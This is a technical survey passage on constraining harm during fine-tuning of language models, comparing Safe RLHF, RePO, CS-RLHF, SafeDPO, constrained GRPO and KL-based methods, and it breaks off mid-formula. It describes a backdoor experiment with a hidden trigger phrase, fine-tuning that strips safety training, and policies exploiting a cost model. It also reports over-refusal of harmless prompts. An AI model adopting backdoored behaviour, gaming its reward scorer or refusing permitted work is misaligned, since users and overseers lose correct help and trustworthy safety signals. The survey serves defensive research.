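A limit on harm can be only partly enforced case by case. Training can penalise every sampled response that scores as harmful, instead of limiting the average score, and in small chat models this has sharply reduced the share of unsafe responses. But no method here reliably removes them all. The penalty applies only to prompts and responses sampled during training, and an imperfect scorer judges which responses are harmful.

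### A limit on average harm

Where CVaR targets a fixed fraction of outputs, a constraint sets a limit on harm. Alongside the reward $r$, each response gets a harm score or "cost" $c$, and training solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $d$ is the highest average harm allowed. The usual way to solve this is to subtract $\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$ from the objective. The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the price of harm and changes during training:

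$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)\big\}$$

Suppose the limit on average harm is 0, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the penalty $\lambda$ is 1. If average harm is 2, it exceeds the limit and $\lambda$ rises to 1.2. If average harm is −0.5, $\lambda$ falls to 0.95 and training can concentrate more on reward. The designer chooses a tolerable level of harm and training finds the penalty that achieves it, whereas with a fixed penalty the designer has to guess a value and see how much harm results.

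*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to make this approach well known for language models. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. One model learned to score helpfulness from these judgements. A second, the cost model, learned to score harm, giving unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores.

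Dai and colleagues first required that no response to any prompt score above zero for harm. They then relaxed this to a limit on the average score, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every response is safe. They trained Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, in three rounds, and human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful afterwards.

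No single method has replaced Safe RLHF, and its successors change different parts of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets the limit on expected harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model is writing. Other successors return to the stricter goal that Dai and colleagues gave up.

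### How safe responses pay for harmful ones

Peng and colleagues named the main weakness of an average limit "safety compensation". For example, the responses to four prompts might have the following harm scores, where any score above 0 is unsafe.

| Prompt | Harm score | Positive part |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 |
| D | +4 | 4 |
| **Mean** | **−0.5** | **1** |

The mean is −0.5, so the limit is met even though the response to D is harmful. The multiplier then falls, so training does less to correct that response. Counting only the positive parts gives a mean of 1, which shows the harm.

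A model can also meet an average limit by becoming needlessly guarded where it was already harmless, rather than by reducing harm where it occurs. Moving A from −3 to −7 lowers the mean as much as moving D from +4 to 0.

Harmful responses to rare cases are especially easy to miss because they have little effect on the mean. If a set of 1,000 cases includes 20 critical ones, and the model's responses score +10 on each of those and average −0.3 on the other 980, the overall mean is −0.09. The limit is therefore met even though every critical response is harmful.

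Peng and colleagues showed the effect in training, too. They chose a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with only a few with their own method. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

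### Penalising only the positive part

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the harm score with its positive part, $\{c\}^+ = \max(c, 0)$. The average of the positive parts can be zero only if the policy never produces a response that scores above zero, so a limit of zero on this average is a limit on every response. The objective becomes

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\{c\}^+\big]$$

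Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and two frozen models score it for helpfulness and harm.
2. For responses with a harm score of 0 or below, the update improves helpfulness alone.
3. For the rest, the update combines helpfulness, with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$, and harm reduction, with weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.
4. The penalty $\lambda$ rises by $\alpha$ times the batch's average positive part, up to a maximum.

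For the four prompts above, $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 1.1, whereas the ordinary multiplier falls to 0.95. It never comes down again, because a positive part can't be negative. At $\lambda = 1$, harm and helpfulness have equal weight on an unsafe response. At 15, the maximum for Alpaca-7B, harm has 94% of the weight. (The training also scales the helpfulness term down separately.)

The third step's use of the advantage for harm works against the aim, because the advantage compares a response's harm score with the score a separate network predicted. If the network predicted a score of 6 and the response scores 2, the response is less harmful than predicted, so the harm term makes it more likely even though it is unsafe.

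#### What the theorem guarantees

Peng and colleagues prove that the new objective has the same solution as the strict problem, in which every response must score 0 or below. If a policy ever produces a harmful response, the average positive part is above zero and the inner maximum over $\lambda$ is infinite, so that policy cannot minimise the objective. If a policy never produces one, the penalty term is zero and only the reward and the KL penalty remain.

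The theorem describes the ideal objective, and several of its assumptions fail in practice. It assumes that $\lambda$ can grow without limit, but training caps $\lambda$ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. It also requires a policy that gives harmful responses zero probability. A standard language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so it can approach this condition but not meet it. The theorem also doesn't show that the training steps find the best policy, and it covers only prompts from the training distribution.

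The ordinary theory of Lagrange multipliers can't help here. It generally requires some policy that falls strictly below the limit, but the limit is zero and an average of positive parts can never be negative. Peng and colleagues therefore call $\lambda$ a penalty rather than a multiplier.

#### Results on two small models

The experiments compare RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. They measure helpfulness as the change in average reward from the starting model.

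| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Average harm | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
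| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows illustrate compensation. On Llama3.2-3B, average harm is far below the limit of 0, yet nearly a quarter of responses are unsafe. RePO reduces the unsafe share to 8.5% with about the same helpfulness.

However, the cost model that judged these responses also supplied the training signal, so a model that had learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes would look safe. GPT-4o is a more independent judge, and it rated 28% of the responses from the RePO-trained Alpaca-7B as unsafe. Some of the difference comes from the prompts, since GPT-4o judged mostly different test sets, on subjects such as hate speech and physical safety. GPT-4o was also instructed to give higher scores for following the user's request, so it may have marked down some harmless refusals. RePO still did much better than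 both alternatives by either measure, but on unfamiliar prompts it fell short of making nearly all responses safe.

The comparison with Safe RLHF does not isolate the effect of the positive part, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it did. For Alpaca-7B they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released, and for Llama3.2-3B they trained the two methods with different learning rates. The experiment on batches of 128 is better evidence for the mechanism.

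### Absolute labels and a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a positive part, but in a different place. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big\{\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\; 0\big\}$$

with $\lambda$ fixed throughout training. The method takes the average first and the positive part second. On the four prompts above, with $d = 0$, that order makes all the difference.

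| Method | Quantity it penalises | Value for the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Mean harm | −0.5 |
| CS-RLHF | Positive part of the mean | 0 |
| RePO | Mean of the positive parts | 1 |

CS-RLHF therefore leaves safety compensation in place. Its harm scores lie between 0 and 1, but low scores can still offset a high one. For example, scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95 have a mean of 0.275, which satisfies a limit of 0.3. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a limit on every sample would make training brittle. This is in tension with their criticism that Safe RLHF lacks the per-instance guarantees needed against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

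The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If rewards have size at most $R_{\max}$ and the penalty $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, then the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit. The bound looks too tight by a factor of two when rewards can be negative, because two policies' rewards can then differ by $2R_{\max}$. More importantly, with rewards of up to 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 requires a penalty of at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty and don't calculate $R_{\max}$, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they trained.

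The stronger contribution of CS-RLHF is its cost model, which learns from responses labelled safe or unsafe rather than from pairs ranked by harm. Pandit and colleagues report cases in which the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. In one case, it gave a score of 0.70, meaning unsafe, to a response that refused to help with social engineering and called it dangerous and unethical. Their own model gave the same response 0.35, meaning safe. They report that their model matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time, and that human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF's responses in about 60% of comparisons.

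Their theoretical explanation for the older model's errors is less convincing. They argue that rankings overwhelm labels because five responses give ten pairs to rank but only five labels. But in the training loss that Dai and colleagues published, every pair contributes one ranking term and two label terms, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

Pandit and colleagues label any information that could assist harm as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. An absolute rule like this could count against a correct answer about a drug's toxic dose, even though a worried parent may urgently need it.

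### Safety labels in preference training

Safe RLHF trains a reward model and a cost model as well as the policy, which takes a lot of memory and computation, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a reward model nor a cost model. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. DPO isn't reinforcement learning in the sense used so far, because the model doesn't generate new responses during training.

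SafeDPO changes the pairs before training starts:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is thrown away.

An optional margin $\Delta$ pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the ideal solution gives unsafe responses zero probability on every prompt, the strict goal that Dai and colleagues relaxed.

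The swap matters more than the filtering. A model trained only on pairs with a safe preferred response answered 26.5% of the 200 unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark harmlessly, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF and 100% for SafeDPO, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. SafeDPO also fully or partly refused 12.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF.

Human judges saw a smaller advantage for SafeDPO. Five annotators rated two responses to each of 100 questions, and gave SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943 and Safe RLHF 0.932. GPT-4 had judged all of SafeDPO's responses to the same dataset's test prompts harmless. The human scores suggest that SafeDPO is a simpler way to reach roughly the same safety as Safe RLHF, and that an automatic judge can miss failures even when it gives a perfect score.

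SafeDPO is of limited use for critical cases because it discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe, which removes the prompts that the model handles worst. If both responses to the chest-pain message advise rest at home, the model learns nothing from the pair, just as it learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every response is wrong.

The proof also assumes that the starting model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is always available and safe. That is reasonable for a request for help building a weapon, but when someone describes a heart attack, a refusal with no advice to seek help may be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

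### A constraint that survives GRPO

GRPO's normalisation can cancel a multiplier just as it cancels a severity weight. Suppose all eight outputs in a group earn the same reward and one breaks a safety rule. If training combines reward and harm into $r - \lambda c$ before normalising, the unsafe output gets an advantage of −2.65 whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.9. When rewards also differ within a group, changing one multiplier alters the shared divisor and so changes the weight of everything else.

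Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, solve this by changing the order. They normalise reward and harm separately and combine the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \lambda_R \,\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} - \sum_k \lambda_k\, \frac{c_{k,i} - \bar c_k}{\sigma_{c_k}}$$

Here $k$ indexes the constraints, bars denote group means and each $\sigma$ is a group standard deviation. In the example, the unsafe output now gets −0.26 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and −2.38 at $\lambda = 0.9$. Each harm score is 1 if an output breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so a designer can state the limit as a rate, such as violations in at most 1% of attempts. Girgis and colleagues found that this gave steadier training and better compliance in a grid game, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

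The limit still applies to an average rate. The new order also doesn't help when all eight outputs break the rule, because the harm part of the advantage is then zero.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on a medical task built from 2,428 real general-practice records. A model questions a simulated patient, can order examinations and tests, and must either diagnose and treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. The harm score counts both missed and unnecessary referrals. The test set contains 201 patients who needed referral and 284 who didn't.

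| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct diagnosis | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The constraint helped very little where it mattered most. The three rates of missed referral correspond to about 180, 168 and 165 of 201 patients. Ordinary and constrained GRPO differ by only three patients, which could easily be due to chance. Training improved diagnosis by almost 12 points, but the trained model still managed most high-risk patients itself instead of referring them.

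Several things could explain the weak result. Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, so the penalty for harm couldn't keep rising while the limit was exceeded. Missed and unnecessary referrals share one harm score, so a reduction in one can offset an increase in the other. The starting model also rarely made the right choice. If it misses a referral 89.6% of the time, a group of eight contains only misses at least 42% of the time, and the constraint then gives no signal. Chen and colleagues say the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

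A model's size and medical knowledge don't solve the problem on their own. Of the 16 models that Chen and colleagues tested without further training, Claude Opus 4.7, since succeeded by newer versions, had the highest diagnostic accuracy (70.0%) but missed 67.2% of required referrals. Huatuo-o1 72B missed the fewest, at 39.3%, but referred 60.2% of the patients who didn't need a referral.

### What "every case" leaves out

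Enforcing a harm limit on each response depends on scoring each response correctly. If the cost model scores "rest at home and drink some water" at −1 for the chest-pain patient, the positive part is 0, so RePO treats the response as safe and trains on helpfulness alone. This may make the response more likely. Safe RLHF would still put some pressure against it, because the average cost is higher with a score of −1 than with −3. Ignoring differences below the cut-off stops safe responses from offsetting harmful ones, but it also removes this pressure from harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe.

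The cut-off determines how much risk of harm a response can carry and still count as safe. Dai and colleagues designed the cost model so that a score of $c$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-c})$ that the response is unsafe. A score of 0 therefore means a 50% chance. If the scores are well calibrated, the three "safe" responses among the four prompts have a 5%, 12% and 27% chance of being harmful, and a 39% chance that at least one is. A designer who wants each response to have at most a 5% chance of harm would need a cut-off of about −2.9, which only prompt A meets. A stricter cut-off would catch more harmful responses that now pass as safe, but it would also penalise more harmless ones.

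The cost model's score measures how likely a response is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. A score of 4 means a 98% probability that the response is unsafe, whether it contains an insult or recommends a fatal dose. A response that understates the urgency of an emergency might also fit none of the 14 categories of harm that guided the labels, in which case even a perfectly accurate cost model would miss it.

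Sampling further limits which cases the constraint covers. RePO goes through its prompts once and draws one response to each. If the policy gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt 5% of the time, there is a 95% chance that training never samples that answer for that prompt. The policy may still learn from similar answers to other prompts, but the constraint doesn't apply to a response that was never sampled.

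The same holds for prompts. If one in 10,000 messages describes a particular kind of emergency, a random training set of 27,000, about the size that Kim and colleagues used, contains two or three of them on average and has about a 7% chance of containing none. From their second round onwards, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model to find prompts on which it failed, and added those prompts to the training data. A hospital would need to do the same for its rare emergencies and have clinicians check the harm scores on those cases.

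## Should the model change less on high-stakes inputs?

High stakes alone are not a good reason to make the model change less. Smaller changes help when the model already handles a critical case well and the reward might be wrong about it, but they do harm when the model handles the case badly and the reward is right. The evidence comes mostly from supervised fine-tuning and simulated robots, so it applies only indirectly to reinforcement learning for language models.

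### Why small steps became standard

The idea began with agents that take many actions in a row. In 2002, Kakade and Langford introduced conservative policy iteration, along with an exact formula for how much a new policy $\pi$ gains over the current policy $\pi_0$. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *CUP*, take it as their starting point:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big]$$

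Here $s$ is the state the agent is in, $a$ is its action, $d^{\pi}$ describes how often the new policy visits each state, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The new policy hasn't acted yet, so $d^{\pi}$ can't be measured. In practice, algorithms use the states that the current policy visited, which gives a predicted gain $L(\pi)$ that becomes less accurate as the new policy differs more from the current one.

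Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm from 2015, relies on a limit to that error, which Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, restate. In its standard form, the guarantee is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_0) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}|A_{\pi_0}(s,a)|\;\max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

If the predicted gain exceeds the last term, the new policy is certain to be better. The trust region is the neighbourhood in which an algorithm relies on its prediction.

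The guarantee covers only very small changes to the policy. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and advantages no larger than 1, the fraction equals 39,600. A predicted gain of 0.1 is then guaranteed to produce an actual improvement only if the divergence stays below 0.0000025 in every state. Practical algorithms allow much larger steps. They also limit the average divergence over states because, as Mani and colleagues note, the maximum is intractable.

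Averaging the divergence over all visited states weakens the protection for critical ones. Suppose 2% of visited states are critical and the limit on the average is 0.01. If the policy changes nowhere else, the divergence in the critical states can reach 0.5, which is enough to raise the probability of a dangerous action from 5% to 50%.

The bound also gives little reason for small steps when a model answers each prompt once. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) treats such fine-tuning as a contextual bandit, which has one input, one action and one reward. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so there are no later states to mispredict and the penalty term is zero. The term does matter for an agent that asks questions, like the one Murphy and Saenz trained, because each question affects what the agent knows later. It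 also matters when an algorithm treats every token as a separate action. For a single answer, the remaining reasons for small steps are noisy estimates and errors in the reward.

CUP, short for conservative update policy, adds a limit on harm. Each update has two steps:

1. Change the policy to improve its reward.
2. Project the result back onto the set of policies that meet the limit.

Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the improvement and an upper bound on how far an update can exceed the limit. They report tighter bounds than earlier algorithms and tested CUP on continuous control tasks. However, the limit applies to expected total harm, so it still allows safety compensation. Making the model change less on particular inputs requires a limit that varies with the input.

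### A KL penalty that varies by prompt

Let $\beta(x)$ be the strength of the KL penalty on prompt $x$. The objective for that prompt can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta(x)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta(x)\log Z(x) - \beta(x)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta(x)}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, the best policy is the one with no divergence from $\pi^*$. This has the same form as the optimum in Cho and colleagues' theory, with a penalty that can differ between prompts.

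Suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous answer to a critical prompt 5% of the time and a safe answer otherwise. The rewards for the two answers differ by 2 points, with the higher reward going either to the safe answer, as it should, or to the dangerous one by mistake.

| $\beta(x)$ | Dangerous answers, reward right | Dangerous answers, reward wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 28% |
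| 2 | 1.9% | 12% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 8% |
| No training | 5% | 5% |

Tightly limiting how much the model can change reduces the damage from a wrong reward, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn from a correct one. At $\beta = 4$, a wrong reward does much less damage than at $\beta = 1$, but a correct reward removes less than half of the dangerous answers.

The two effects differ in size because the reference policy gives dangerous answers 5% of the time, so that rate can fall by at most five percentage points but rise by as many as 95. If a designer thinks the reward has a chance $q$ of being wrong on this prompt, $\beta = 4$ gives fewer dangerous answers on average than $\beta = 1$ when $q$ is above about 11%. That threshold depends heavily on how often the reference policy gives dangerous answers.

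| Dangerous answers from the reference policy | Chance of a wrong reward above which $\beta = 4$ beats $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 89% |

A tight limit on how much the model changes makes sense if the model is nearly always right, even if the reward is fairly reliable, but if the model is confidently wrong, the limit mostly preserves the error.

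The threshold is the same whether the harm from a dangerous answer is 1 or 1,000, because the harm multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Higher stakes make it more important to choose $\beta$ well, but they don't determine whether it should be large or small. A designer who cares only about the worst possibility would still prefer $\beta = 4$, since 8% is better than 28%.

A tighter limit can also cancel a severity weight. The best policy depends only on $r/\beta(x)$, so multiplying both the reward and $\beta$ by 4 on a critical prompt leaves it unchanged. A team that adds a heavier penalty to produce larger gradients on critical cases, and then raises $\beta$ there as a precaution, may end up with the same best policy as before.

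The formula doesn't account for the fact that prompts share parameters. A strong penalty on critical prompts has no effect in a batch that contains none, yet updates on the ordinary prompts in that batch can still change how the model answers critical ones. A designer could add critical prompts to every batch only to compute the KL penalty, which doesn't require a reward. This would help preserve the model's good answers to those prompts, but wouldn't teach it to improve them.

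### Setting the limit from estimated risk

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the KL penalty according to the estimated risk of each training example or batch. Their method applies to supervised fine-tuning and aims to stop harmful training data from undoing a model's safety training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s$$

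where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss and $s$ is the estimated risk, between 0 and 1. At zero risk, the KL term has one-ninth of the task's weight. At maximum risk, it has nine times as much.

Either a probe or a larger language model can estimate risk. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the reference model's internal activations after the prompt and before any output. The larger language model rates outputs for harmfulness from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 becomes a risk of 0.5, which makes $\beta$ 0.5 as well. Both estimates had rank correlations of about 0.95 or higher with human ratings, and they gave nearly identical results in training.

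In the main test, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models, with three to eight billion parameters, on 300 harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models complied with 96% to 97% of harmful requests. With the adaptive penalty, they complied with 2% to 9%. With constrained SFT, a rival method that mainly protects the first few tokens of each answer, they complied with 4% to 14%.

This test doesn't show that adapting the penalty helps, because every example was harmful and a strong penalty was always best. When Goel and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.9, two of the models complied with 9.3% and 6.7% of harmful requests, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% under the adaptive penalty.

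#### The same limit blocks good lessons

A test with a hidden trigger phrase shows the trade-off more clearly. The training data contained 150 harmful requests answered with refusals, and 150 harmful requests that included the trigger phrase and had harmful answers. It therefore trained both safe and harmful behaviour on equally risky prompts. The table shows how often two of the models gave harmful answers.

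| Model and training | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 17.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 3.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive penalty | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 18.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, adaptive penalty | 12.7% | 18.0% |

The adaptive penalty blocked most of the harmful behaviour that training would have taught, but also much of the good behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning taught two of the five models to refuse nearly all the harmful requests without the trigger, while the adaptive versions kept most of their original failures to refuse. The reported uncertainties are as large as eight points, but both models show the same pattern. The other three models were already safer before training, so they had less to learn from the refusals. A probe that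 reads only the prompt can't distinguish good training examples from bad ones, because it detects whether the topic is dangerous but not whether the training answer is good.

#### Harmless examples can still do damage

Risk estimates can also miss the examples that cause the harm. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-mini, one of the five models, on school mathematics raised its rate of harmful answers from about 1% to 29%. With the adaptive penalty, the rate still rose to 19%. Mathematics problems look harmless, so the penalty presumably stayed weak.

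An adaptive penalty should be most useful on mixed data, where it can limit the model's change strongly on the few harmful examples and weakly on the rest. Goel and colleagues tested mixtures in which 1% to 9% of the examples were harmful. These are the averages over the five models and five mixtures.

| Training | Harmful answers | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83% | 0.71 |
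| Constrained SFT | 7.4% | 0.68 |
| Adaptive penalty | 3.9% | 0.69 |

The adaptive penalty looks best overall, although it lowers the win rate by about two points. The comparison doesn't include a fixed KL penalty, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from adapting the penalty.

In 14 of 15 comparisons across three of the models, the harmful-answer rate is exactly 4.00 points lower with the adaptive penalty than with Constrained SFT. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a constant gap, so this result needs an explanation or a replication before anyone relies on it.

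#### What the proof assumes

Goel and colleagues prove that adaptive weights do at least as well as any fixed weight. Let $q(\beta, r)$ be the quality of the trade-off between usefulness and safety at KL weight $\beta$ and true risk $r$, and let $\beta^*(r)$ be the best weight for that risk. By definition,

$$q\big(\beta^*(r),\, r\big) \ge q(\bar\beta,\, r)$$

for every fixed weight $\bar\beta$. Averaging over examples gives the theorem. The adaptive rule is strictly better if the fixed weight is worse for some share of the examples.

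The result is correct but modest, since choosing the best option for each example can't be worse than using one option for all. It assumes the designer knows both the true risk and the best weight for it. It doesn't show that $0.1 + 0.8s$ is close to the best rule, or even that the best weight rises with risk. In the 5% example, the best weight depends on whether the reward is right.

A further theorem shows that imperfect risk estimates reduce quality by at most a constant times their average error, $\mathbb{E}[|s-r|]$. Goel and colleagues treat the high rank correlations as indirect evidence that this error is small, but rank correlation measures only the ordering. An estimator that always reported a tenth of the true risk would have a perfect rank correlation, but an example with a risk of 0.9 would get a KL weight of 0.17 instead of 0.82. The average error can also be small when the errors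 on the most important examples are large. If 2% of examples are critical and the estimator misses all of them, the average error could be only 0.02.

### Limiting only the safety tokens

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varies the limit by token instead of by example. Its method, PACT, holds the model close to its reference on a short list of words that matter for refusing harmful requests, and lets it change fairly freely elsewhere. It too applies to supervised fine-tuning.

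They found the words by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful questions and ranking tokens by how much more probable the safety training had made them. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide". Raising the scores of the top 50 tokens in the base model cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking those tokens raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had little effect.

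During fine-tuning, PACT applies a KL penalty to those 50 tokens and gives more weight to the higher-ranked ones. It applies the weights to the reference probabilities but not to those of the model in training, so the target differs from the reference. If "cannot" had twice the weight of "can" and the reference gave them equal probability, the target would be 67% for "cannot" and 33% for "can". PACT therefore pushes the model towards typical refusal words as well as limiting how much it changes.

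PACT also corrects a weakness in the reference model. In supervised training, the reference predicts each token from the prompt and the preceding part of the training answer. If that answer has already begun to comply with a harmful request, the reference becomes less likely to refuse, which weakens the signal that should protect the model being trained. PACT therefore blends in predictions that the reference makes from the answer without the prompt.

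Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones for each of three tasks. They measured harmful-answer rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the original model's rate was 7%.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary / PACT | Harmful answers, ordinary / PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.7% / 80.9% | 94.5% / 29.5% |
| Film-review sentiment | 95.9% / 92.8% | 95.0% / 20.5% |
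| News topics | 89.9% / 89.1% | 95.0% / 13.5% |

These reductions are large and the loss of accuracy is small, but after the mathematics task the model was still about four times as likely to give a harmful answer as it was originally.

Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time on the news task, and the results give less support to the title's claim about a few tokens.

| Method | Harmful answers |
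|---|---|
| KL penalty on all tokens | 73.0% |
| Only on safety tokens | 69.0% |
| With weights for important tokens | 51.5% |
| With the answer-only reference | 10.5% |
| With that correction fading later in the answer | 13.5% |

Limiting the penalty to safety tokens removed four points, while correcting the reference removed 41. No experiment combined the corrected reference with a penalty on all tokens, so a better reference alone might produce most of the method's benefit.

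The token list is also specific to refusals. For the patient with chest pain, the important words are more likely to be "emergency", "now" and "home". Holding a triage model to its old probability of writing "I cannot" wouldn't protect that patient. A clinical version would need its own list, taken from a model that already handles emergencies well.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

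The trade-off carries over to reinforcement learning, but the numerical settings don't. With the KL term as Goel and colleagues compute it, the loss for a one-token answer is lowest when the model mixes the training data with the reference:

$$\pi = (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{data}} + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

For the reference policy that gives the dangerous answer 5% of the time, this produces the following rates.

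| KL weight | Data always gives the safe answer | Data always gives the dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 90.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 14.5% |

A strong limit again blocks both harm and improvement. In this supervised setting, however, a weight of 0.9 caps the damage from bad data. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, because the change depends on both $\beta$ and the size of the reward. If a faulty reward favoured the dangerous answer by 10 points instead of 2, that answer's probability would reach 39% even at $\beta = 4$.

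The reference model's weakness probably carries over to reinforcement learning. When the model being trained begins an answer with dangerous advice, the reference model is given the same beginning and may also continue with dangerous advice. The KL penalty would then fall mainly on the first few tokens and do little to correct the rest.

### Larger updates against rare unsafe actions

SHAPO, the method of Mani and colleagues, is a reinforcement learning method and takes a different approach. Instead of making every change smaller, it makes updates against rare bad actions larger and updates towards rare good actions smaller. Each update has four steps:

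1. Compute the ordinary gradient from the current data.
2. Use it in reverse to find a nearby policy that looks worse, within a KL limit $\delta$.
3. Compute the gradient again at that worse policy.
4. Apply this second gradient to the original policy.

The worse policy gives bad actions more probability and good actions less, so the second gradient pushes harder against bad actions and more weakly towards good ones.

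Mani and colleagues work this out exactly for a policy that draws its action $a$ from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary gradient for an action with advantage $A$ is $Aa$. The SHAPO gradient is

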